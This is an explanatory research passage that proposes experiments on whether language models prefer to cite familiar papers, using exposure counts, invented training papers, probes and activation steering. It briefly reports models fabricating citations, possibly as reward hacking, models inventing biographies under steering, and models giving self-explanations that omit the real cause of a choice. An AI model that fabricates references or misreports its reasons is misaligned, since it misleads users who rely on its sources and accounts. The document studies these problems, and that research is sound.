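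Chen and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to detect errors from this model's internal activity. A classifier trained on titles could detect errors in titles but did little better than chance on authors or years, and classifiers trained on the other parts were similarly limited. If one signal for "this paper is familiar" controlled whether every part came out right, a classifier trained on one part should have worked at least somewhat on the rest. This is evidence against a single familiarity signal, but it isn't decisive, because the model may represent names, numbers and titles so differently that a classifier trained on one wouldn't work on the others even if their errors had the same cause.

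For each part of a reference, the researchers also picked out between 30 and 224 neurons, out of almost 1.8 million, that were more active when that part was wrong. They had the model write references again with these neurons amplified or switched off, and measured the accuracy of the corresponding part:

| Part of the reference | Unchanged model | Neurons amplified fourfold | Neurons switched off | Random neurons switched off |
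|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons made every part of the reference less accurate, so they can cause errors. Amplifying the neurons for titles also reduced the accuracy of author names to zero, so the effect was not always specific to one part. Switching the neurons off improved titles and author names, but not years or venues. Each condition had only about 100 references, so the six-point gains amount to about six references and could easily be due to chance.

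Even if the improvement is real, the model might be recalling the same papers more accurately, or it might be switching to better-known papers, which are easier to get right. Chen and colleagues measured whether the references were correct, but not how often people had cited the papers, so we can't tell from their results whether these neurons affect which papers the model chooses or only how well it reproduces them.

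## How could one test whether familiarity causes the choice of citation?

The most direct test would make a paper more familiar to a model without changing anything else about the paper, then check whether the model cites it more. Researchers could do this by repeating mentions of the paper in the training text or by altering the activity inside the model that tracks how well known the paper is. No published study appears to have used either method for citations, so the experiment below is a proposal, although researchers have already tried most of its parts on countries, brands, athletes or films.

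The first three steps measure whether a model, given two papers that suit a claim equally well, prefers the one that appeared more often in its training data. Step 4 creates familiarity through training. Steps 5 and 6 look for a familiarity signal inside the model and change it.

### Step 1: Count exposure in the training text

The experiment needs a model whose training text is public, such as one of the OLMo models. He, He and colleagues (2025) showed in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* that counting names in such a text is practical. They built a compressed index of Dolma, the 11-terabyte collection released with the OLMo models. Counting 100 names took 20 minutes with the index and 20 hours without it.

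Many studies instead use a stand-in for exposure, such as page views, citation counts or the number of entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, but these can be poor substitutes. When He and colleagues compared Wikidata counts with counts in Dolma, the correlation between their logarithms was only 0.29, so one accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. In the study by Mozafari and colleagues, page views tracked exposure much better overall, but were almost unrelated to it among the least mentioned items. That is a serious problem here because every comparison includes a little-known paper.

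A noisy proxy for exposure usually makes the effect of exposure look smaller than it is. Citation counts, which Niimi used, can also make the effect look larger, because they partly reflect a paper's quality.

Direct counting is also difficult, because a paper goes by several names. The 1973 paper on availability may appear under its full title, as "Tversky and Kahneman (1973)", or as "the original availability study". In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences matter by asking for the same fact under different names. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, changing the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7 per cent of cases.

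Nishida and colleagues also counted mentions of a particular name separately from mentions of the person or thing under any name. For standard names, the total count still predicted Pythia-12B's accuracy after they controlled for mentions of the name used in the question (a partial correlation of 0.15), but the count for that name added nothing after they controlled for the total (−0.01). For alternative names, both counts helped predict accuracy. The experiment should therefore record all mentions of a paper and, separately, mentions in the form that the prompt uses.

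Searching for more names also brings in more false matches. "Buffalo" may be a city or a football team, and most documents that contain the word "availability" have nothing to do with psychology. *LMEnt* measured what share of the passages found by a search mentioned the intended item. This share fell to 84 per cent for exact standard names, and to 27 per cent when the search ignored capital letters and included every alias. It stayed above 97 per cent with an index that used hyperlinks and software for working out what each phrase refers to. A simpler method might be enough for papers: counting a passage only if part of the title appears near an author's surname, and having people check a sample for each paper.

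It would also help to count how often the paper appears alongside the topic of the claim, since models strongly favour the *New England Journal of Medicine* for medicine but not for computer vision. Mentions that praise the paper should be counted separately from those that criticise it, since a total count would not distinguish them.

Even direct counts can fail to predict behaviour. *MemoReason* (2026) tested whether replacing the names in a document with fictitious ones reduced OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy more when the original names were frequently mentioned. Across 100 documents, the correlation was −0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.25 to 0.03. Frequency may not have mattered in that task, or averaging over all the names in a document may have hidden its effect. Counting each paper separately avoids the second problem.

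### Step 2: Find papers that suit the same claim

For each claim, researchers would look for two papers that support it equally well but differ in how often they are mentioned. Across the pairs, the more familiar paper should have from 1 to about 1,000 times as many mentions as the other. To keep one person's habits from dominating, several specialists would rate each paper's relevance to the claim on a seven-point scale, seeing only the title and abstract. The two papers should also be similar in age, title length and number of authors.

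Equal ratings do not guarantee equal relevance, because ratings are noisy. Suppose the famous papers on a topic have an average relevance of 5.5 and the obscure ones 4.5, and half the variation in ratings within each group is noise. If raters give a famous paper and an obscure one a 5 each, the best estimates of their true relevance are 5.25 and 4.75. A model might then choose the famous paper because it is slightly more relevant.

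More raters would shrink this gap, and showing each abstract under both papers' names, as in the text-swap experiments, would remove it. Researchers should first reword the abstracts to make it harder for the model to recognise which paper each one came from.

Researchers should also check that the model can recall both papers, by describing each one and asking for the reference. Abdallah and colleagues made a similar check in their multiple-choice study. When their models had answered a question correctly without options, they still got it right only 52 per cent of the time in the "popular trap". About 29 per cent of the errors in the trap were on questions that the same model got right when the correct answer was the most famous option.

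Abdallah and colleagues take this as evidence that famous options draw models away from correct answers they would otherwise give. But four of the models were about as accurate overall in both versions, so about as many of their answers must have changed from wrong to right in the trap version as from right to wrong. The proposed experiment should therefore count changes in both directions.

### Step 3: Relate the choice to exposure and relevance

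The model would see a claim and two papers, and say which one it would cite. Each pair would appear in both orders. If A is the paper listed first, one can fit the formula

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = a + b ln(N_A / N_B) + c (r_A − r_B),

where N is the number of mentions in the training text and r is the relevance rating. The number a measures any advantage of being listed first, b the effect of exposure and c the effect of relevance.

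The formula follows from a model by Abdallah and colleagues, in which the probability of an option is proportional to a popularity term multiplied by a belief that does not depend on popularity. If the popularity term is N^b and the belief is e^(cr), dividing the probability of A by that of B and taking the logarithm gives the formula without the term a.

In an invented example, b is 0.3 and one paper has 100 times as many mentions as an equally relevant rival. The odds of choosing it are 100^0.3, or about 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 per cent. The table shows the probability for other values, ignoring the order of the list:

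| Exposure ratio | b = 0.05 | b = 0.3 | b = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 to 1 | 53% | 67% | 91% |
| 100 to 1 | 56% | 80% | 99% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 59% | 89% | 99.9% |

When b is 1, the model chooses papers in proportion to their mentions. When b is 0, exposure makes no difference.

The formula also shows how much relevance it takes to offset fame. If b is 0.3 and c is 0.7, an obscure paper needs a rating about two points higher to be chosen as often as one with 100 times the mentions. Noise in the ratings matters because, with the same c, a half-point advantage in relevance that the ratings missed would lead the model to choose the famous paper 59 per cent of the time, even if b were 0.

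A large effect would be easy to detect. In 100 pairs with a 100-fold gap, a slope of 0.3 would give about 80 choices of the better-known paper, compared with 50 by chance. With a slope of 0.05, about 600 such pairs would be needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Asking about the same pair many times is not a substitute for more pairs. Lehmann and colleagues found a modest effect of fame in factual comparisons, which suggests planning for a small slope.

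The order in which a test presents two papers could also affect the model's choice. He et al. asked OLMo2-32B whether one person was married to another, using couples in which one name was at least 100 times as frequent as the other. The model recognised 71 per cent of the marriages when the more frequent name came first in the question, but only 45 per cent when it came second. Showing each pair of papers in both orders would keep a similar effect from being mistaken for a preference.

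Researchers would then repeat the test without a list, giving the model only the claim and asking it to cite a paper from memory. The model will fabricate some of these references, and researchers should count those as a separate outcome.

A model may fabricate citations because training has rewarded it for doing so, not only because it can't recall the right reference. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes testing this by comparing requests whose answer is a real but obscure paper with requests that have no answer. A model that fabricates only because it can't retrieve the reference should behave similarly in both cases.

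### Why the slope might be negative

The brand a model recommends sometimes differs from the one it names first. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of brand. When asked to name a running shoe brand, the models usually named Nike, but when asked to recommend one and then pick, they usually chose Brooks. The most common answer changed in 26 of the 42 categories. On average, a model gave its own usual answer 89 per cent of the time when naming a brand and 31 per cent when picking one.

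Parikh traced part of this change to later training. In three openly documented series of models, direct preference optimisation raised the share of picks going to the recommended brand over the commonly named one by 11 to 24 percentage points. It also tended to favour brands that were less obvious to the base model, though the correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.23). If citations work the same way, preference training could reduce or reverse a tendency to cite well-known papers.

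By contrast, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that ten reward models, which score answers during this kind of training, all gave higher scores to more common words on a prompt about the "best" thing. After an adjustment for positive words being more common, only two still clearly did so, although eight did on a prompt about the "worst" thing.

Exposure may also determine which answers a model considers but not which one it gives. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), models gave single-word answers in 96 categories, such as trees and gemstones. They tended to choose common words more often, but the most popular answer was the most common word in only 14 categories. On average, the top answer received 63 per cent of responses, whereas it would have received 12 per cent if the models had chosen words in proportion to their frequency.

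Researchers should estimate b separately for the base model and each later stage of training, and separately for requests to name, to recommend and to cite a paper. They should also record both the model's probabilities and the papers it picks, because in one of Parikh's three series the picks changed at a later stage than the probabilities did.

### Step 4: Repeat invented papers in training

A positive slope in step 3 could still arise because well-known papers differ from obscure ones in some unmeasured way. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing papers and deciding at random how well known each one becomes.

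Researchers could invent titles, authors and abstracts for, say, forty papers, and remove any that the model associates with real work. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, used a similar check for skincare brands. They generated thirty invented names for each of four types of product, removed any that at least one of three models claimed to know specific facts about, and kept nine for each type.

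The model's training would then continue on ordinary text mixed with passages about the invented papers. Ten papers would appear once, ten would appear 10 times, ten 100 times and ten 1,000 times, for a total of 11,110 passages. At 150 tokens each, these passages would make up less than 0.2 per cent of a run of a billion tokens. Four copies of the model would be trained, with the papers rotated so that each one appeared at a different frequency in each copy. Differences in content could then not explain a preference for papers that appeared more often.

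Each passage should include the title and first author but use different wording, so that the model doesn't just memorise one block of text. The passages would describe the paper neutrally in the main version, praise it in a second and criticise it in a third, with the same number of mentions in each. This complements Song and colleagues' experiment with invented shops, which kept exposure equal and changed which shop had the better products.

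After training, the model would choose between invented papers of equal relevance, both from a list and from memory. If b is 0.3, each tenfold increase in mentions should double a paper's odds of being chosen. The model would then choose a paper mentioned 1,000 times over one mentioned once in 89 per cent of cases. Testing four levels of mentions would also show whether the effect grows steadily or appears only above a threshold.

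The timing of the passages could distort the result. In *LMEnt*, the model learned the most new facts in the last part of training, so passages placed near the end might have more influence. Researchers could spread the passages evenly, finish with ordinary text, and test several saved versions of the model. They should also keep a running count of mentions for each version, as Chan and colleagues did.

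The size of the effect may differ in ordinary training, because a thousand mentions in a billion tokens are 7,400 times as dense as a thousand in OLMo 3's 7.4 trillion. The experiment can show that repetition can change which source a model cites, but step 3 is a better guide to how much it does so in practice.

Different models may also react differently to repetition. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) tested this in simulated social media. Repetition raised Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of how true posts were and, even more, its ratings of how important they were. It had no clear effect on either rating in GPT-5-nano. The citation experiment would therefore need to include more than one model.

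### Step 5: Find a signal that predicts exposure

Researchers would next record the model's internal activity as it reads each paper's name, and train a probe, a simple formula that estimates exposure from that activity:

ln N ≈ w · x + k.

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the name at one layer, and training the probe sets w and k. The probe should work on papers it was not trained on, including the invented ones from step 4.

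Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, did something similar with 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 fabricated ones. Brzezinka trained a probe to distinguish well-known names from fabricated ones, then checked whether its scores also rose with page views among the real names. The average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in seven models adapted to Polish, but at most 0.11 in five models from the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 families. A probe that separates real names from fabricated ones may therefore be a poor measure of how well known the real ones are.

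Two of the Polish models were made by training existing models on more Polish text. Their correlations were 0.36 and 0.28, compared with 0.19 and 0.10 for the original models. This suggests that further exposure makes the signal more finely graded. Step 4 would test this by controlling the number of mentions.

A probe can also succeed by using the spelling of a name. In Brzezinka's study, a classifier that saw only short sequences of letters scored up to 0.79 at separating real from fabricated names, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.86 to 0.93. For papers, researchers should check how well the title's wording alone predicts exposure. The invented papers give a cleaner test because how often the model saw each one was assigned at random, so it isn't systematically related to the wording.

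### A precedent from recommender systems

Researchers have already found and changed a popularity signal in systems that recommend films, beers and restaurants. *From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026) describes their method, PopSteer, which works on SASRec, a model that predicts a user's next choice from earlier ones.

Ahmadov and Mansoury first trained a sparse autoencoder on SASRec's internal representation of each user. They then created artificial users who had chosen only items from the most popular tenth, and others who had chosen only from the least popular tenth. For each unit in the autoencoder, they measured how differently it responded to the two groups:

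d = (average for popular − average for unpopular) / typical spread within a group.

To steer the recommendations, they reduced the activity of units with a high positive d and increased that of units with a strongly negative d. The size of each change depended on d and on how much the unit's activity normally varied.

They compared this with two controls. One added random noise to the same units, and the other made changes of the same size to randomly chosen units. The table gives the share of all items that the system recommended at least five times, at the loosest of three reported thresholds for selecting units:

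| Data | PopSteer | Noise in the same units | Same changes to random units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MovieLens (films) | 57.1% | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| BeerAdvocate (beers) | 30.0% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| Yelp (restaurants) | 35.8% | 33.9% | 33.8% |

The advantage is clear for films and beers but small for restaurants. At the strictest threshold on Yelp, the random units did slightly better than PopSteer, at 34.5 per cent compared with 34.1.

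Reducing the activity of the units for popular items spread recommendations more evenly, while reducing the activity of the units for unpopular items had the opposite effect. This is stronger evidence of the units' role than a change in one direction, which general damage to the model could also cause.

The changes also reduced accuracy. In an earlier version of the work, Ahmadov and Mansoury's *Opening the Black Box* (2025), steering all 4,096 units on the film data lowered a standard measure of concentration from 0.749 to 0.668 but made the ranking about 5 per cent less accurate. Random noise that reduced accuracy by a similar amount lowered concentration only to 0.739. The 2026 study found that suppressing the popularity units harmed accuracy sooner than boosting the others did, probably because the system relies on features of popular items to make good recommendations.

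PopSteer therefore supports the idea that a popularity signal can affect what a model selects. However, it changed the representation of the user's taste, not how familiar an individual item was, and it did not hold the relevance of the items fixed. A citation experiment has to change how familiar a source is while holding its relevance fixed.

A second recommender study, *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026), used the difference between average activity for popular and unpopular histories as its direction. It used a probe to choose where in the model to intervene, and varied the strength by user because the same strength for everyone would overcorrect for some users. In the citation experiment, a single strength could similarly be too weak for some papers and too strong for others.

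### Step 6: Change the signal and hold relevance fixed

The model would receive the same claim, abstracts and names as in step 3. Researchers would strengthen the familiarity signal only at the tokens that name one of the papers, by adding the direction in which the probe's estimate of exposure rises, much as Ferrando and colleagues added their features for known and unknown names. They would then measure how the odds of choosing that paper change.

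Step 3 predicts the size of the effect. If b is 0.3 and the change multiplies the probe's estimate by ten, the odds should roughly double. A much smaller effect would suggest that the model's preference mostly depends on something else.

A second version would set the signal to the same value for both papers, to test whether the model's original preference for the better-known paper depends on the signal. If it does, b should fall towards zero. Adding a signal, by contrast, shows only that the signal can influence the choice.

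Three controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- **Random directions.** Changes of the same size in random directions show how much any disturbance affects the choice.
- **Text fluency.** Familiar titles may also be easier for the model to predict. A second probe would find the direction that tracks this, and researchers would remove its overlap with the familiarity direction. They would also test the fluency direction by itself.
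- **Title length.** The same procedure would show whether the apparent familiarity signal partly reflects short titles.

Researchers should derive the directions from one set of papers and test them on another. Before counting any result, they should also check that the model can still answer simple questions about both abstracts.

### What each explanation predicts

The four main explanations make different predictions about the choice between equally relevant papers:

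| Explanation | Step 3: real papers | Step 4: repeated invented papers | Step 6: stronger familiarity signal for one paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed recall | Exposure matters from memory, but not with a list | Repetition increases citations from memory only | No change with a list |
| Familiarity as a stand-in | The better-known paper wins with a list too | Neutral repetition makes a paper win more often with a list | The model chooses that paper more often, and the controls have little effect |
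| Learned reputation | The better-known paper wins mainly when most mentions are favourable | Praise helps and criticism hurts at the same number of mentions, while neutral repetition does little | Little change, unless the signal also carries reputation |
| Preference for certain content | The choice follows the abstract when the names are swapped | The model has the same favourites at every level of repetition | No change |

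Several explanations may be true at once, so the size of each effect matters as well as whether it exists. If b were positive in step 3 but neutral repetition had no effect in step 4, the preference for famous papers would probably come from their reputation or quality. If repetition had an effect in step 4 but changing the signal had none in step 6, repetition might act through a part of the model that the probe missed.

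A model that favours familiar sources may be substituting familiarity for a judgement of how well each source supports the claim, or it may be using familiarity as a sensible cue when it has little other information. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the model only titles in some trials and full abstracts in others. Only the second explanation predicts that familiarity will matter less when the model has the abstracts.

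### Pitfalls

A probe may find a signal that the model doesn't use. In Brzezinka's study, the largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models all had internal activity that distinguished real names from fabricated ones. Yet none of them declined to answer in any of its 1,600 responses, 400 of which were about people and places that did not exist. Without step 6, success in step 5 would therefore be only weak evidence about citation.

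Conversely, a strong effect from changing a signal does not show that the model normally uses it. Brzezinka also steered Gemma-4-12B, the only model tested that declined questions by itself. Pushing the signal towards "unfamiliar" raised the share of well-known athletes it declined to describe from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing it towards "familiar" reduced the share for unknown and fabricated athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model invented biographies for them. But among the unknown and fabricated names, the signal's level without steering barely predicted which questions the model declined.

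Strong changes can also break the model. At the strengths where Brzezinka's familiarity direction had its full effect, random directions of the same size made every output incoherent. This shows that the familiarity direction had a different effect from a random change, but we can't tell from incoherent outputs how a working model would have responded to a different meaningful change. The citation experiment should use the smallest changes that have a measurable effect, and compare them with random changes that leave the output coherent.

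Choosing between two papers is also different from writing a review. In Parikh's study, models included the brand they would normally name in 83 per cent of their recommendation lists, but picked it only 31 per cent of the time. A famous paper might similarly appear in most reference lists but not be chosen when the model can cite only one. Researchers should repeat steps 3, 4 and 6, but have the model write a paragraph and choose its citations from a longer list.

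A model's own explanation of why it chose a paper is weak evidence, although asking for one would be easier than running these tests. Lehmann and colleagues found cases in which models seemed to choose first and then produce numbers to justify the choice. One can use step 6 to check such explanations. If strengthening the familiarity signal changes the choice, and the model then says it chose the new paper because it better matches the claim, the explanation omits the cause of the change.

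With so many models, prompts, layers and strengths to choose from, researchers could easily find a combination that gives a positive result by chance. They should publish their hypotheses, formulas and rules for excluding data before starting. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* did this for all four of its experiments and also registered the title each would have if it found nothing.
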